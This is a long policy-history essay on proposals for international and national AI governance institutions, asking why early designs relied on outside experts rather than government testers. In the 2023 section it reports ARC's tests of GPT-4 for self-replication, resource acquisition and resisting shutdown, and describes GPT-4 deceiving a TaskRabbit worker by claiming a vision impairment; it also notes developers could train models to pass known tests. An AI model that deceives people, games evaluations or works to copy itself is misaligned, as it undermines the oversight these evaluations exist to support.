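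Stix divided capacity into technical and human. Technical capacity includes computing power, datasets and testing facilities, which would let an institution run its own tests and follow progress in AI. Human capacity can come from outside, through a network of individual experts or a formal panel, or from an in-house team with technical, legal and ethical expertise. Stix thought an institution could well use both. But she asked how staff without enough expertise of their own would know what to ask the outside experts.

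Stix warned that if an institution has no technical means of its own to verify claims about what AI can do, the people making those claims may become its only source of information and can shape the rules to suit themselves. Some in-house ability to test would shift some of that influence to governments. Stix thought companies might benefit too, because better-informed officials would write fewer knee-jerk rules. The argument about dependence is stronger than the one about speed, because it applies even when the outside experts are quick and competent.

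Stix used a future European AI Agency as her running example and sketched versions that would coordinate national bodies, analyse the state of AI, develop policy or investigate whether others were following the rules. An agency that analysed AI could forecast the technology's progress and monitor the effects of systems already in use. She wrote that it would matter a great deal whether investigators could legally demand internal documents or had to rely on the goodwill of those they investigated. She did not choose between these options, whereas Whittlestone and Clark had ruled out privileged access.

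Stix's paper is some evidence against the claim that early designers of international institutions ignored testing, because it describes how a body with several member countries could test AI itself. But it does not propose national testers, since the staff of a European agency work for an international body. Stix was also comparing options, and wrote only that technical infrastructure "could" play an important role. She saw a problem with international staff, too, because member countries expect a share of the posts and may fill them for political reasons. This could leave gaps in expertise and make the institution rely on outside panels again.

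### Licensing private regulators instead

Jack Clark had earlier helped propose almost the opposite remedy, in which private companies would do much of the regulating. He and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield made the proposal in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), written while he was at OpenAI. They started from the same shortage of expertise in government, but thought that governments would always have too little money for the task. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the entire budget of the US National Science Foundation was about $6 billion. The officials who designed regulation had mostly studied the humanities or social sciences, and few engineers joined them.

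In a regulatory market, the government decides what regulation must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses several private regulators, and every company in the industry has to hire one of them. The regulators work out how to reach the government's targets and compete on cost and efficiency. The government audits the results and can withdraw a licence. Clark and Hadfield hoped that the prospect of profit would draw safety researchers out of AI companies and into these private regulators.

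One example was commercial drones. An attacker can make small changes to an image that cause a drone's vision system to misread it. The government might set an acceptable frequency of successful attacks. A private regulator would then keep a secret collection of altered images, test its clients' models on them and help fix the weaknesses. The government might stage its own attacks to audit the regulator.

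Regulators that compete for customers could win them by being lenient. Clark and Hadfield acknowledged this danger and gave two examples. The first was the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose bonds they rated and gave top ratings to securities that collapsed in 2008. The US government had relied on these ratings in its own rules without properly supervising the agencies. The second was the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model involved in two crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2019. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of its safety work to manufacturers' own employees. In 2014, one of its inspectors was responsible for nearly 400 of these employees and reviewed the work of 9. Clark and Hadfield argued that independent firms would have less of a conflict of interest than a manufacturer's employees, and that any such scheme needs adequate government oversight.

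That reply implies that regulatory markets also need in-house capacity, because a government that cannot test AI systems will find it hard to tell a strict private regulator from a lax one. They may need less of it, since Clark and Hadfield imagined officials overseeing perhaps 5 or 10 regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Scherer's worry about salaries also applies less, because private regulators can pay market rates, but the government still has to hire the people who audit them. Seen this way, Clark's two papers are easier to reconcile than they look, since the measurement tools he proposed in 2021 would give an auditor much of what they need.

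Clark and Hadfield conceded that if only two or three firms develop a particular type of AI, they will not provide enough business for several competing regulators. That is a serious problem for frontier models, which few companies can afford to build. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical study of regulatory markets, asks whether developers would leave AI companies to found new regulators or existing institutions would divide the market. Its basic model also assumes a government strong enough to make every AI company use a regulator.

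The proposal has lasted. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark 2023) still starts from the premise that legislatures and regulators lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into legal requirements. The journal version (Hadfield and Clark 2026) describes a "technical deficit" in government and a "democratic deficit" when industry writes the standards. The democratic deficit is the main objection to leaving standards to companies. It applies less to a regulatory market, where elected governments choose the goals, but private firms would still make many of the detailed judgements about what counts as safe.

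Clark and Hadfield's scheme was more international than Scherer's or Whittlestone and Clark's. They wanted several governments, each with its own targets, to license the same private regulator. They found a partial precedent in medical devices, where Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single audit by an approved private organisation. The number of manufacturers taking part rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. Clark and Hadfield thought poorer countries could benefit from the oversight that richer ones paid for, but they also saw a risk that if every government counts on the others to check the regulators, governments as a whole may spend too little on checking.

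## Why the early international designs relied on outside experts

A good explanation of the eight designs has to cover both the forums of outside experts and the international inspectorates, whose staff are also outsiders to any single government. It also has to show why none of the designs added testers in national governments. Some of the usual explanations come from the designs' authors. Others are guesses made with hindsight, and with only eight designs it is easy to find a guess that fits.

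### Borrowing from existing bodies

The early designs may have relied on outside experts because their designers copied existing institutions. If so, each design should put technical work where its model does, and the designs fit this quite well. Nindler took the idea of inspectors from the IAEA, and the French and Canadian panel began as an imitation of the IPCC. Chesterman openly modelled his agency on the IAEA, so at least one author gave this reason himself. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that their authors often discussed the IAEA as a model. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) still uses both the IAEA and the IPCC as references.

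However, copying the IAEA should have led designers towards technical staff. Trevor Findlay, who wrote the IAEA chapter in Microsoft's collection, reports that the agency has research laboratories in Austria and Monaco and about 2,560 employees from more than 100 countries. Governments also have their own experts, and the American, Russian and Chinese delegations include specialists from national nuclear bureaucracies, government laboratories and regulators. States have the main responsibility for nuclear safety and security, and the agency mostly advises and assists them.

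Findlay also notes that governments ran almost all of the small nuclear industry of the 1950s, whereas AI expertise is concentrated in a few companies and countries. The IAEA's founders could therefore assume that the leading governments already employed people who understood reactors. Designers who modeled an AI institution on the IAEA could not assume the same about AI, so they would have had to ask for national experts explicitly.

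Hatz argues that authors often use the nuclear comparison for purposes other than finding a template. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from plans that failed, and use nuclear history to make radical proposals respectable. She lists Chesterman among the authors who warned that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, and that AI had produced no shared alarm like the one after Hiroshima. He knew that the model fitted badly in places, but other designers may have been less careful. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), people who listed institutional analogies for AI had seldom examined them in detail.

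The nuclear field also offered a national model, a regulator with its own engineers, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Hatz describes work applying such domestic models to AI as relatively new, and the main works she discusses on this all date from 2024 or 2025. Some of their authors want deep technical expertise inside the regulator, or want public bodies to take part directly in the most safety-critical model evaluations. Because the nuclear field offered both national and international models, copying from it cannot by itself explain why earlier authors chose the International Atomic Energy Agency over the US regulator. They probably chose it because they were asking what states should build together.

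Designers who copied the IPCC had a different problem. The IPCC depends on published research, and an AI panel on this model would have had plenty of experts but rather little evidence for them to assess, unless somebody else did the testing. *International AI Institutions* cites Roberts, who noted that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments came before the IPCC, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who warned that researchers on digital technology often cannot get the data they need.

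### No general-purpose model to test

For most of the period, no general-purpose model was in wide use. Microsoft's chronology of AI technology and policy starts in December 2022, when ChatGPT passed a million users in less than a week. There was also no accepted way to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and such tests became prominent only in 2023.

The early designers may have left out in-house testers because there was nothing general enough to test. Erdélyi and Goldsmith wrote mainly about particular products, which fits this explanation. Their 2018 paper opens with self-driving cars, medical diagnosis, product recommendations, fraud detection and predictive policing. Transport, health and financial regulators already oversaw several of these fields, so a central team of AI testers would have been a slightly odd fit. But this explanation is inferred in hindsight,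 and Erdélyi and Goldsmith did not say that they would have proposed testers if there had been something more general to test.

The lack of a suitable model explains why the early designs contain no hacking or weapons tests, but it explains much less well why they contain no national testers of any kind. The US government was already testing narrow AI systems through NIST, which had been running face recognition algorithms for years, and Scherer had proposed a federal agency with its own tests in 2016. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy also wanted an agency to track AGI projects long before anyone had an AGI to examine.

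### Uncertainty and the six trade-offs

Erdélyi and Goldsmith gave the fullest reasons for starting with a loose forum. They began with Abbott and Snidal's distinction between hard and soft law. Hard law binds the parties, is precise (or becomes so through later rulings), and gives a third party the power to interpret and apply it. An agreement becomes softer as any of these features weakens. Institutions vary in a similar way, from the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has a treaty and a permanent bureaucracy, to the informal Basel Committee.

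They then applied six trade-offs to AI. In each, the formal option has advantages they expected to matter later, while the informal option suits a field where states do not yet agree.

| Formal option or informal option | Why AI might need the formal option | Why they would start with the informal one |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitments or flexible cooperation | States will probably want sincere cooperation, and violations will be hard to detect | Nobody can foresee the problems, and the parties differ radically |
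| Delegated authority or state autonomy | Strong oversight will probably be indispensable against cheating | Military AI and data mining affect national security, so states will not give up decisions |
| Collective or close control of information | States would have to disclose more to show that they comply with a treaty | States guard information about powerful technologies |
| Low long-term costs or low initial costs | Standard procedures pay off once members have expertise and agree | Regulation is urgent, and a full agreement would take too long |
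| Complex or minimal administration | Binding rules for many members need oversight, dispute settlement and a larger bureaucracy | The organisation must first settle its purpose, membership and agenda |
| Routine management or management of uncertainty | Shared ideas can later support formal arrangements | AI is new, complex and unpredictable |

Erdélyi and Goldsmith's remark that detecting violations would take "considerable technical expertise and capacities" belongs to the first trade-off. In the theory they used, hidden violations are a reason for binding commitments, so the remark supports a strong institution, presumably one with skilled staff. They put this off because states did not know enough about AI to agree on what should bind them.

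They reasoned the same way about delegated authority. They concluded that an organisation with legislative, judicial and enforcement powers would suit AI better, but that agreement on one was "off the table" for the time being. A soft institution would give states time to learn, try out solutions and find common ground. Specialists in AI, law, politics and ethics would join the first deliberations, and the organisation would regularly consult officials, companies and academics. If this produced enough agreement, states could add binding rules, and then the oversight and staff to enforce them.

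Their precedent for such a change was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), an informal arrangement that gradually turned into the WTO. They did not insist on the second stage, because other bodies had done well by staying informal, including the Bank for International Settlements in its early years. They chose consultation partly as a first step, because they thought states would accept nothing stronger. They had some grounds for pessimism. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) recalled in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that the G7 group of rich democracies rejected the French and Canadian panel in 2019, even though it had no powers over anyone.

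Cihon and colleagues cite research that associates uncertainty about technology and states' preferences with somewhat more centralised institutions. They thought a central body could also make better use of forecasts. But they warned that large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries needed 8 months to agree on tariff cuts under the GATT, while the round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months. They expected AI negotiations to be especially hard because a few states have the most at stake, and because expertise is uneven among states and between states and industry.

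Nindler and Chesterman faced similar uncertainty to Erdélyi and Goldsmith and still proposed agencies. Choosing a loose forum also does not determine who employs the experts. States could send their own testers to one, as they send bank supervisors to the Basel Committee. Soft guidance arguably makes national staff more important, since no international inspector will check whether anyone follows it. Uncertainty is therefore a good explanation for why Erdélyi and Goldsmith's design lacks powers, but it does not explain well why the design also lacks testers.

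### Too few specialists

Another possible reason is that poorer states had hardly any AI specialists, so a shared pool would have been fairer. If this was the reason, the designers should have complained about unequal expertise and offered shared staff as the remedy. Cihon and colleagues came close when they wrote that if several international organisations govern AI, each has to pay for machine learning experts, who are in high demand, and that poorer states struggle to take part in many forums at once. But their argument is mainly about cost, and it compares one international body with several.

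Erdélyi and Goldsmith worried more directly about inequality, but they used it to argue against binding commitments and did not propose a shared laboratory. The claim that pooling expertise seemed fairer is therefore partly an inference. Pooling would not make states equal either. Findlay writes that only a handful of states can keep track of everything the IAEA does. Most importantly, a shortage of specialists in poor countries does not explain why nobody asked France or the United States to employ testers and share their results.

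The designers may have thought that no government could hire AI researchers, but Erdélyi and Goldsmith did not argue this in their 2020 revision. They attributed governments' shortage of expertise to how complex AI is and how quickly it changes. Scherer, and separately Clark and Hadfield, did worry about pay or the shortage of technical staff, but they were proposing regulators rather than treaties.

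The early international designs involved outsiders mainly because of a theory of regulation. According to this theory, no single party has the knowledge or power to regulate a complex modern field, so officials, companies and others should write the rules together. Even a ministry full of AI researchers would need to involve companies and academics, partly because people are more willing to accept rules they helped write. The supposed difficulty of hiring therefore explains less of these designs than it first seems to.

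The early designers also saw that outside experts can lose interest. Many groups had recruited volunteers to work on AI policy, but little of their work had led to action, and enthusiasm was already falling in some groups. The designers' answer was to give participants clearer objectives and better coordination, though hiring salaried testers would have been another option.

The hiring explanation is especially weak for the six designs that give work to an international body, because that body would be recruiting the same people and might find it harder than a rich government would. The IAEA hires under UN rules that take geographical balance into account, and according to Findlay its regular budget has not grown in real terms since 1985. Someone who believed that the US government could not compete with Google for researchers should have expected an agency like the IAEA to do even worse.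 That belief leads more naturally to volunteer panels or private regulators.

### How international bodies get their expertise

International organisations often use outsiders, so a design that assigns testing to an agency may not make clear whether the agency's own staff would do it. According to University of Oxford guidance for academics, many of these organisations pay external research teams, while the OECD does most of its research in-house. K4D's *How do development agencies organize in house expertise*, a survey of eleven agencies, found that the UN Development Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization brought in outside experts or volunteers when needed. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit (1999) called using outside expertise sound practice where an organisation has none of its own.

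Relying on outside experts also has drawbacks. In *Contracting Development*, Seabrooke and colleagues found that consultants defer more to their professional peers and to donors than to an organisation's staff and the member states concerned. In AI, those peers would often work at the companies whose models were being tested. The organisation also loses institutional memory. Seabrooke and Sending, who drew on interviews with staff and managers at the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and other bodies between 2011 and 2014, describe international organisations as open systems rather than self-contained bureaucracies.

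The Joint Inspection Unit (2023) advised UN organisations to identify critical, continuing jobs done under non-staff contracts and consider turning them into staff posts, as the World Food Programme had done after a review in 2021. Model evaluation would be such a job, since every new model needs testing. Most of this research concerns development aid, where advice on a farming project may go out of date more slowly than an AI test. The comparison still suggests an AI inspectorate could end up hiring the same contractors as a national government that has no testers of its own.

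### The authors' professions

The remaining explanation is that lawyers and scholars of international relations wrote the designs, and so thought more about treaties and voting rules than about computers and staff. None of them says this directly, so it is an inference from circumstantial evidence. Wilson and Chesterman trained in law, Erdélyi worked in a law school by 2020, and she and Goldsmith took their six trade-offs from research on international law and institutions.

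But Goldsmith and Yampolskiy are both computer scientists, and neither of their designs is known for national testers. Scherer, a lawyer, wanted government testers to have a developer's complete source code. Profession is therefore a rather poor predictor of who would propose testing. With eight designs, some by teams from mixed professions, any influence it had would be hard to measure.

The split between domestic and international research probably mattered more. Cihon and colleagues observed in 2020 that most AI governance research concerned national and sub-national levels, and that work on global governance was still fairly new. Scherer, and later Whittlestone and Clark, wrote about what a government should be able to do at home, so people who designed treaties could leave that subject to them. Erdélyi and Goldsmith explicitly set aside the design of national regimes.

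### Which explanations survive

The authors' reasons explain their choice of institutions fairly well, though none rules out national testers. Chesterman had a precedent in the IAEA. Erdélyi and Goldsmith doubted that states would agree to anything binding, and thought that regulators should share their work with outsiders in any case.

The early designs probably left out in-house government experts for two reasons, though both are inferences. Different people wrote about domestic capacity and treaty design, and before general-purpose models spread, there seemed to be little urgency to combine the two subjects. Pooling expertise and the difficulty of hiring mattered less, if at all, and the authors' professions are the least likely explanation.

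Later events can test the two main inferences. AI models changed between 2022 and 2023, while the authors' training and the available precedents hardly did. If the lack of models to test was a large part of the reason for relying on outside experts, proposals for international institutions should have begun to include government testers soon after ChatGPT appeared. If the division between domestic and international research mattered more, governments should have introduced national testers first, and treaty designers should have followed later.

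## The international proposals of 2023

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let a small outside team test whether the model, acting on its own, could copy itself to new machines, acquire money and computing power, and resist attempts to shut it down. The team, ARC Evals, was part of a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center and later became METR.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the test, in which ARC put the model inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. ARC then asked whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money and paid access to a language model, could earn more money and set up further copies. ARC also set GPT-4 narrower tasks, such as tricking a particular person with a phishing message, installing a language model on a new server and hiding its traces. In one task, GPT-4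 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating themselves, but it had limited access. OpenAI gave it several early versions but no way to train them further, which the UK institute now asks developers to provide. ARC also never had access to the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that nobody could reliably judge the released model until ARC had tested that version and done its own training. No standard for such access existed yet in January 2026, when *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposed levels covering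 what testers can do with a model, what the developer tells them and how long they have access.

ARC was part of a larger exercise. From August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts, including specialists in chemistry, biological risks, nuclear risks and cybersecurity. Those working on weapons compared GPT-4 with search engines on the same questions and found that it sometimes saved several hours of research without a loss of accuracy. The cybersecurity specialists found that it could explain some software flaws but was poor at exploiting them. OpenAI acknowledged that most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that its choice of experts probably influenced which risks they found. OpenAI also chose the subjects and the terms of access, whereas a government with its own technical staff could have chosen at least the testers and the subjects.

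### Who should test for extreme risks

Two months later, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) turned this sort of testing into a general scheme. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities and research groups. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Evaluators would test separately whether a model could cause such harm and whether it was inclined to. The abilities they would look for included hacking, manipulation, help with weapons and the self-replication that ARC had tested. The paper's rule of thumb was that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if it were misused or pursued the wrong goals.

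Developers would start testing early, looking for warning signs in smaller models. They would repeat the tests at intervals while training the large model, and test again before release. A bad enough result would delay or stop the training.

The scheme assigns testing to the developer's own staff, outside researchers and independent auditors, but not to government staff. Shevlane and colleagues thought the developer's own tests were irreplaceable because its staff know the model best and have the deepest access. They asked policymakers to track dangerous capabilities, pay for a better supply of outside evaluators, make audits compulsory and write the tests into regulation. In a mature system, a regulator or an auditor might have to approve a risky training run. Whittlestone and Clark, who had argued two years earlier that governments should measure AI themselves, were both co-authors.

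Some of the paper's warnings would have supported the case for a public testing body. A developer can train a model to pass tests the developer has already seen, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggested that developers and auditors keep some tests private. They also worried that published results could encourage weapons programmes or reveal a coming product to competitors. Governments are used to keeping such secrets, although a private auditor under contract could keep them too.

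### An inspectorate for superintelligence

*Governance of superintelligence*, published by OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever on 22 May 2023, called for something like the IAEA to oversee any project above some threshold of capability or computing power. This international authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards and restrict how widely a company deployed a model.

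OpenAI's proposal, like Nindler's and Chesterman's, places expertise with the staff of an international body. But OpenAI's authority would test AI systems routinely, unlike Chesterman's forensic team. OpenAI suggested that companies could first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily and that individual countries could then implement it. A country that did so would presumably need people who could run the tests, so the proposal implies national testers as a step toward an international agency.

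### Four institutions and where they would get their experts

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, published in July, spread the work over four possible bodies:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to assess opportunities and risks, as the IPCC does for climate change.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance.
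- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it.
- An AI Safety Project would employ leading researchers and engineers, on the model of CERN, to make AI systems more reliable and harder to misuse.

The first relies on outside experts. The Safety Project comes much closer to a testing body, because it would have its own computing power, engineers and agreements with developers for access to their models. Its research could include evaluating what models can do. Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to lead it, and said it need not be intergovernmental.

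The IPCC's latest assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, and Ho and colleagues recognised that an AI panel would have far fewer. They suggested that the Commission could encourage more research by organising workshops and publishing research agendas. They also called the Commission and the Safety Project an obvious pair, since the Project could supply evidence for the Commission to assess. This is a sensible remedy, but the evidence would come from an international or mixed project, and most governments would still depend on research they had not done themselves.

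Ho and colleagues saw access to models as the main weakness of the Safety Project. Researchers who can study a model closely may be able to copy it, so companies would hesitate to give them access. Ho and colleagues thought researchers could develop evaluations just by querying a model, while studying its internals required the weights but might not require the newest model. The first claim looks optimistic, since ARC could query GPT-4 and still could not reach a reliable judgement.

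The Governance Organization could monitor states by having them report on themselves. More intrusively, it could check whether they had adopted and enforced good rules, as ICAO does in aviation. The strictest option would be to detect and inspect large data centres. Ho and colleagues also wanted the organisation to help countries set up and maintain regulatory regimes, in which national regulators would mainly apply standards written elsewhere.

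### Certifying countries instead of companies

Of the 2023 proposals, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, August 2023) relies most on national bodies. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave each one to regulate the companies on its territory. The proposed organization is modeled on the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering.

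States would first agree on minimum standards. The organisation would then check whether each country's rules met them and whether the country enforced those rules. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips. One of the standards could be a commitment to the import ban, as Trager, Kreps and Harack explained in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*. International enforcement usually fails because each state leaves it to the others. Under this proposal, the penalties would already be in national law, so states would have to coordinate to avoid imposing them.

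Trager and colleagues gave two reasons for using domestic regulators. Countries with leading AI companies fear that foreign inspectors would spread their secrets, and a domestic regulator can react faster when a company breaks the rules. Both reasons also apply to testing. The secrecy argument seems stronger, since an international team with standing access could act quickly but could hardly stop member states from doubting its staff's loyalty.

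Countries unable to monitor companies themselves could ask the international organisation to do it for them. This would pool expertise and let a country join without building its own testing team. Trager and colleagues nonetheless recommended that governments get help to create "domestic regulatory capacities for AI", and that states work towards agreement on minimum standards and model evaluations. They wanted a global summit to set milestones, with the regime's structure settled within six months of the summit.

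This plan is the clearest exception in 2023 to the pattern of the earlier designs, but it calls for national regulators without requiring that they test models themselves. A regulator might test models with its own engineers, or it might employ lawyers who check that a company has hired an auditor. In the second case, the country could be certified with very little in-house technical capacity. The plan also leaves out AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, where governments might be expected to have the most in-house expertise.

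### One laboratory for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, October 2023) proposed the most centralised design of the year, a single, highly secure facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would forbid all other training runs above a limit (the paper suggested 10^24 arithmetic operations), and cloud computing companies would have to block them.

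Hausenloy and colleagues objected to relying on evaluations. They argued that a model might improve quickly during training, so testing the finished product would come too late, and that governments do not wait for somebody to build a biological weapon before regulating it. They cited Shevlane and colleagues as an example of this approach, which is somewhat unfair because that paper recommended tests before and during training. The two papers disagree more seriously about who should respond to a worrying result. Shevlane and colleagues mostly left the response to developers, with regulators or auditors perhaps having a say later, whereas MAGIC's staff would hold the model themselves and could stop.

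The consortium would solve the access problem completely, because the same people would build and study the models, but nobody outside it could check their work. Hausenloy and colleagues expected that cloud companies' existing records would make new domestic monitoring by governments unnecessary. But a footnote suggests a second, lower threshold, above which national authorities would monitor training runs closely, demand reports and carry out regular audits. This would give national staff substantial work if states did it themselves, but it is a small part of the design. Hausenloy and colleagues also did not address whether the proposed moratorium was politically feasible.

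### Proposals for national governments

Proposals for domestic policy went further towards in-house capacity, though in different ways. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, went furthest. In June 2023 it proposed Sentinel, a national laboratory that would research and test AI for safety and provide the expertise for a British regulator and eventually for an international one. The proposal therefore connected governments' in-house capacity with international institutions, which earlier writers had treated separately, and it would build the national staff first.

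*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) set out a regulatory system for the most capable models, mainly with the United States in mind. Developers would register and report to the government. Regulators could audit them "directly, or via third parties", and developers might eventually need a licence to release a frontier model or even to train one. The paper treats outside scrutiny as a basic safety standard. Testers could include experts from government agencies. They would need enough skill, access and time to draw out a model's abilities, because a shallow test could give false assurance.

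Anderljung and colleagues wrote that a regulator without enough expertise risks capture by the industry, and that governments should make building this expertise a priority. Stix had made a similar argument two years earlier. But Anderljung and colleagues also wanted governments to support a market of private testing and auditing organisations, and they left open how much testing the regulator would do itself. Several of the 24 authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which might have had reasons to prefer private auditors to officials. However, the paper also discusses fines and licences, which weakens the suspicion that the companies' interests shaped the proposal.

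Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, asked for much less. They wrote in June, the week three leading AI companies promised the British government early access to their models. Under their voluntary scheme, companies would report to the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence on each major new model, ideally starting a month before training. The reports would include the amount of computing power in use and the results of the company's own evaluations. A policy manager and two specialists would read them and advise the rest of government.

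Mulani and Whittlestone argued that early access could not replace these reports, partly because the reports would probably include evaluations that the government lacked "the capacity or expertise to run". The government surely did lack that capacity in mid-2023, but this meant it would depend for its facts on the companies it was watching, a problem Whittlestone had warned about in 2021. The two presented the scheme as a pilot, and a staff of three is a cheap way to begin. They also worried that a company might run fewer tests if bad results could be used against it, and suggested assurances about how officials would use the information, which a government that ran its own tests would have less need to offer.

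The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (July 2023) closely followed Whittlestone and Clark's earlier paper. The institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, argued that the government needed its own monitoring system because outside suppliers of information have their own interests. It gave the example of GPT-4, whose size, training data and computing power OpenAI had withheld. Unlike academics, governments can compel companies to disclose such information.

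The Ada Lovelace Institute mainly wanted officials to collect information about AI, such as records of accidents, figures on the use of computing power and notice of large training runs. It was sceptical of standard performance tests, which show how well a system does on set tasks but reveal little about its effects on society. Regulators could inspect and test systems for compliance with particular laws, and a central body might deal directly with the developers of general-purpose models. This is a form of in-house capacity, but more for gathering statistics than for probing systems for weaknesses.

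### How far the proposals turned to national testers

The table sorts the eight proposals in the same way as the earlier designs, with a column for what national governments would do.

| Place for expertise | Proposal | Who would test or check | Role of national governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of an international body | OpenAI | An international authority | Could introduce parts of the scheme first |
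| Staff of an international body | Hausenloy and colleagues | The consortium's researchers | Block large training runs, audit smaller ones |
| Outside experts and an international body | Ho and colleagues | A safety project, possibly also a standards body | Apply international standards |
| National and international staff | Trager and colleagues | National regulators, with an international service for states that want it | Regulate companies and enforce trade bans |
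| National staff and outside experts | Anderljung and colleagues | Regulators or third parties, alongside developers | Audit, enforce and perhaps license |
| National staff, using companies' results | Mulani and Whittlestone | The companies | Read reports and advise ministers |
| National staff | Ada Lovelace Institute | Regulators, for particular laws | Collect and compel information |
| National staff | Tony Blair Institute | A national laboratory | Fund and run the laboratory |

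Only Sentinel centres on a national body whose main work includes testing. One of the four international designs gives national authorities the leading role, but as regulators. Scholars had become much more interested in testing since 2022, but most still expected companies, auditors or international staff to do it.

The British government appears to have moved first. It announced the Taskforce in April, before any of the eight proposals appeared, and had secured the promises of early access by the time Mulani and Whittlestone wrote. Ho and colleagues mention the Taskforce, and Hausenloy and colleagues cite a separate note by Miotti on what its priorities should be, so outsiders were responding to a body that already existed, at least on paper.

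There is also evidence that the government was carrying out other people's ideas. The tests came from companies and a nonprofit, and ARC had finished its work on GPT-4 before ministers announced anything. The case for public measurement had been made two years earlier. The Taskforce's chairman, Ian Hogarth, was an investor from outside government who co-wrote an annual survey of AI and had published an essay in April calling for a slower race towards very powerful AI. It was also not obvious at first that the Taskforce would be a testing body. In July, Ho and colleagues still described it as exploratory and thought it might turn into a multilateral research effort or even develop frontier models. The April announcement therefore does not show that the government had already settled on testing.

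On balance, people outside government supplied the methods and most of the arguments, while the British government decided that a public body with its own staff should use those methods. The Tony Blair Institute deserves some credit for that decision, though it proposed its laboratory two months after the government announced the Taskforce.

After ChatGPT and GPT-4, designers of international institutions began to include testing because of these models, but they mostly still assigned it to international bodies. This suggests that earlier designers left out national testers less because they lacked a suitable model than because different people wrote about domestic capacity and about treaties. However, a few months is a short time to judge by, and Ho and colleagues had discussed early versions of their work at a seminar in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

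By the summer of 2023 the two groups were beginning to overlap. Five of the eleven people who wrote the July paper on international institutions, including Ho and Trager, also contributed to the paper on domestic regulation published the same month. Trager's plan to certify national regulators followed in August.

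## From UK taskforce to AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2024

When the British government launched its Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April 2023, testing AI models was at most a small part of the plan. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT. In *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, ministers promised "sovereign" AI capabilities, wider use of AI across the economy and better public services, with the first pilots due within six months. They also promised work on safety, largely because businesses and the public would be more willing to adopt systems they trusted. The £100 million would pay for infrastructure and for AI in public services. Tech Monitor reported that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said he would take the Taskforce's advice before deciding whether Britain should build its own model to compete with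 OpenAI's and Google's.

In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) in June, Sunak described the same £100 million as more than any other government was spending on AI safety. This description was generous, because ministers had set the money aside for other things seven weeks earlier. Sunak also announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes.

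Six days later, ministers named the investor Ian Hogarth as chair (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). He would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and focus for the first few months on safety research ahead of an international summit in the autumn. Ministers wanted the Taskforce to move as fast as the Vaccine Taskforce had during the Covid-19 pandemic. Hogarth often called it a start-up inside government, but its spending went through the usual Treasury controls.

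Hogarth explained the change of emphasis to a House of Lords inquiry on 12 September, in a hearing published as the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). He said the Taskforce would deal with the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons first, because people at the leading companies had begun to warn about them, and turn to the opportunities later. He said he had learned from building companies that people who try to do everything at once tend to get nothing done.

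The government had renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce five days before the hearing. The new name reflected its role in evaluating risks from the most advanced systems, according to the ministerial statement *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (UK Parliament, 2023). But besides safety research, the Taskforce was still supposed to find new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthen the country's AI capabilities, according to IT Brief UK's *AI Taskforce gathers momentum to advise UK government* (2023).

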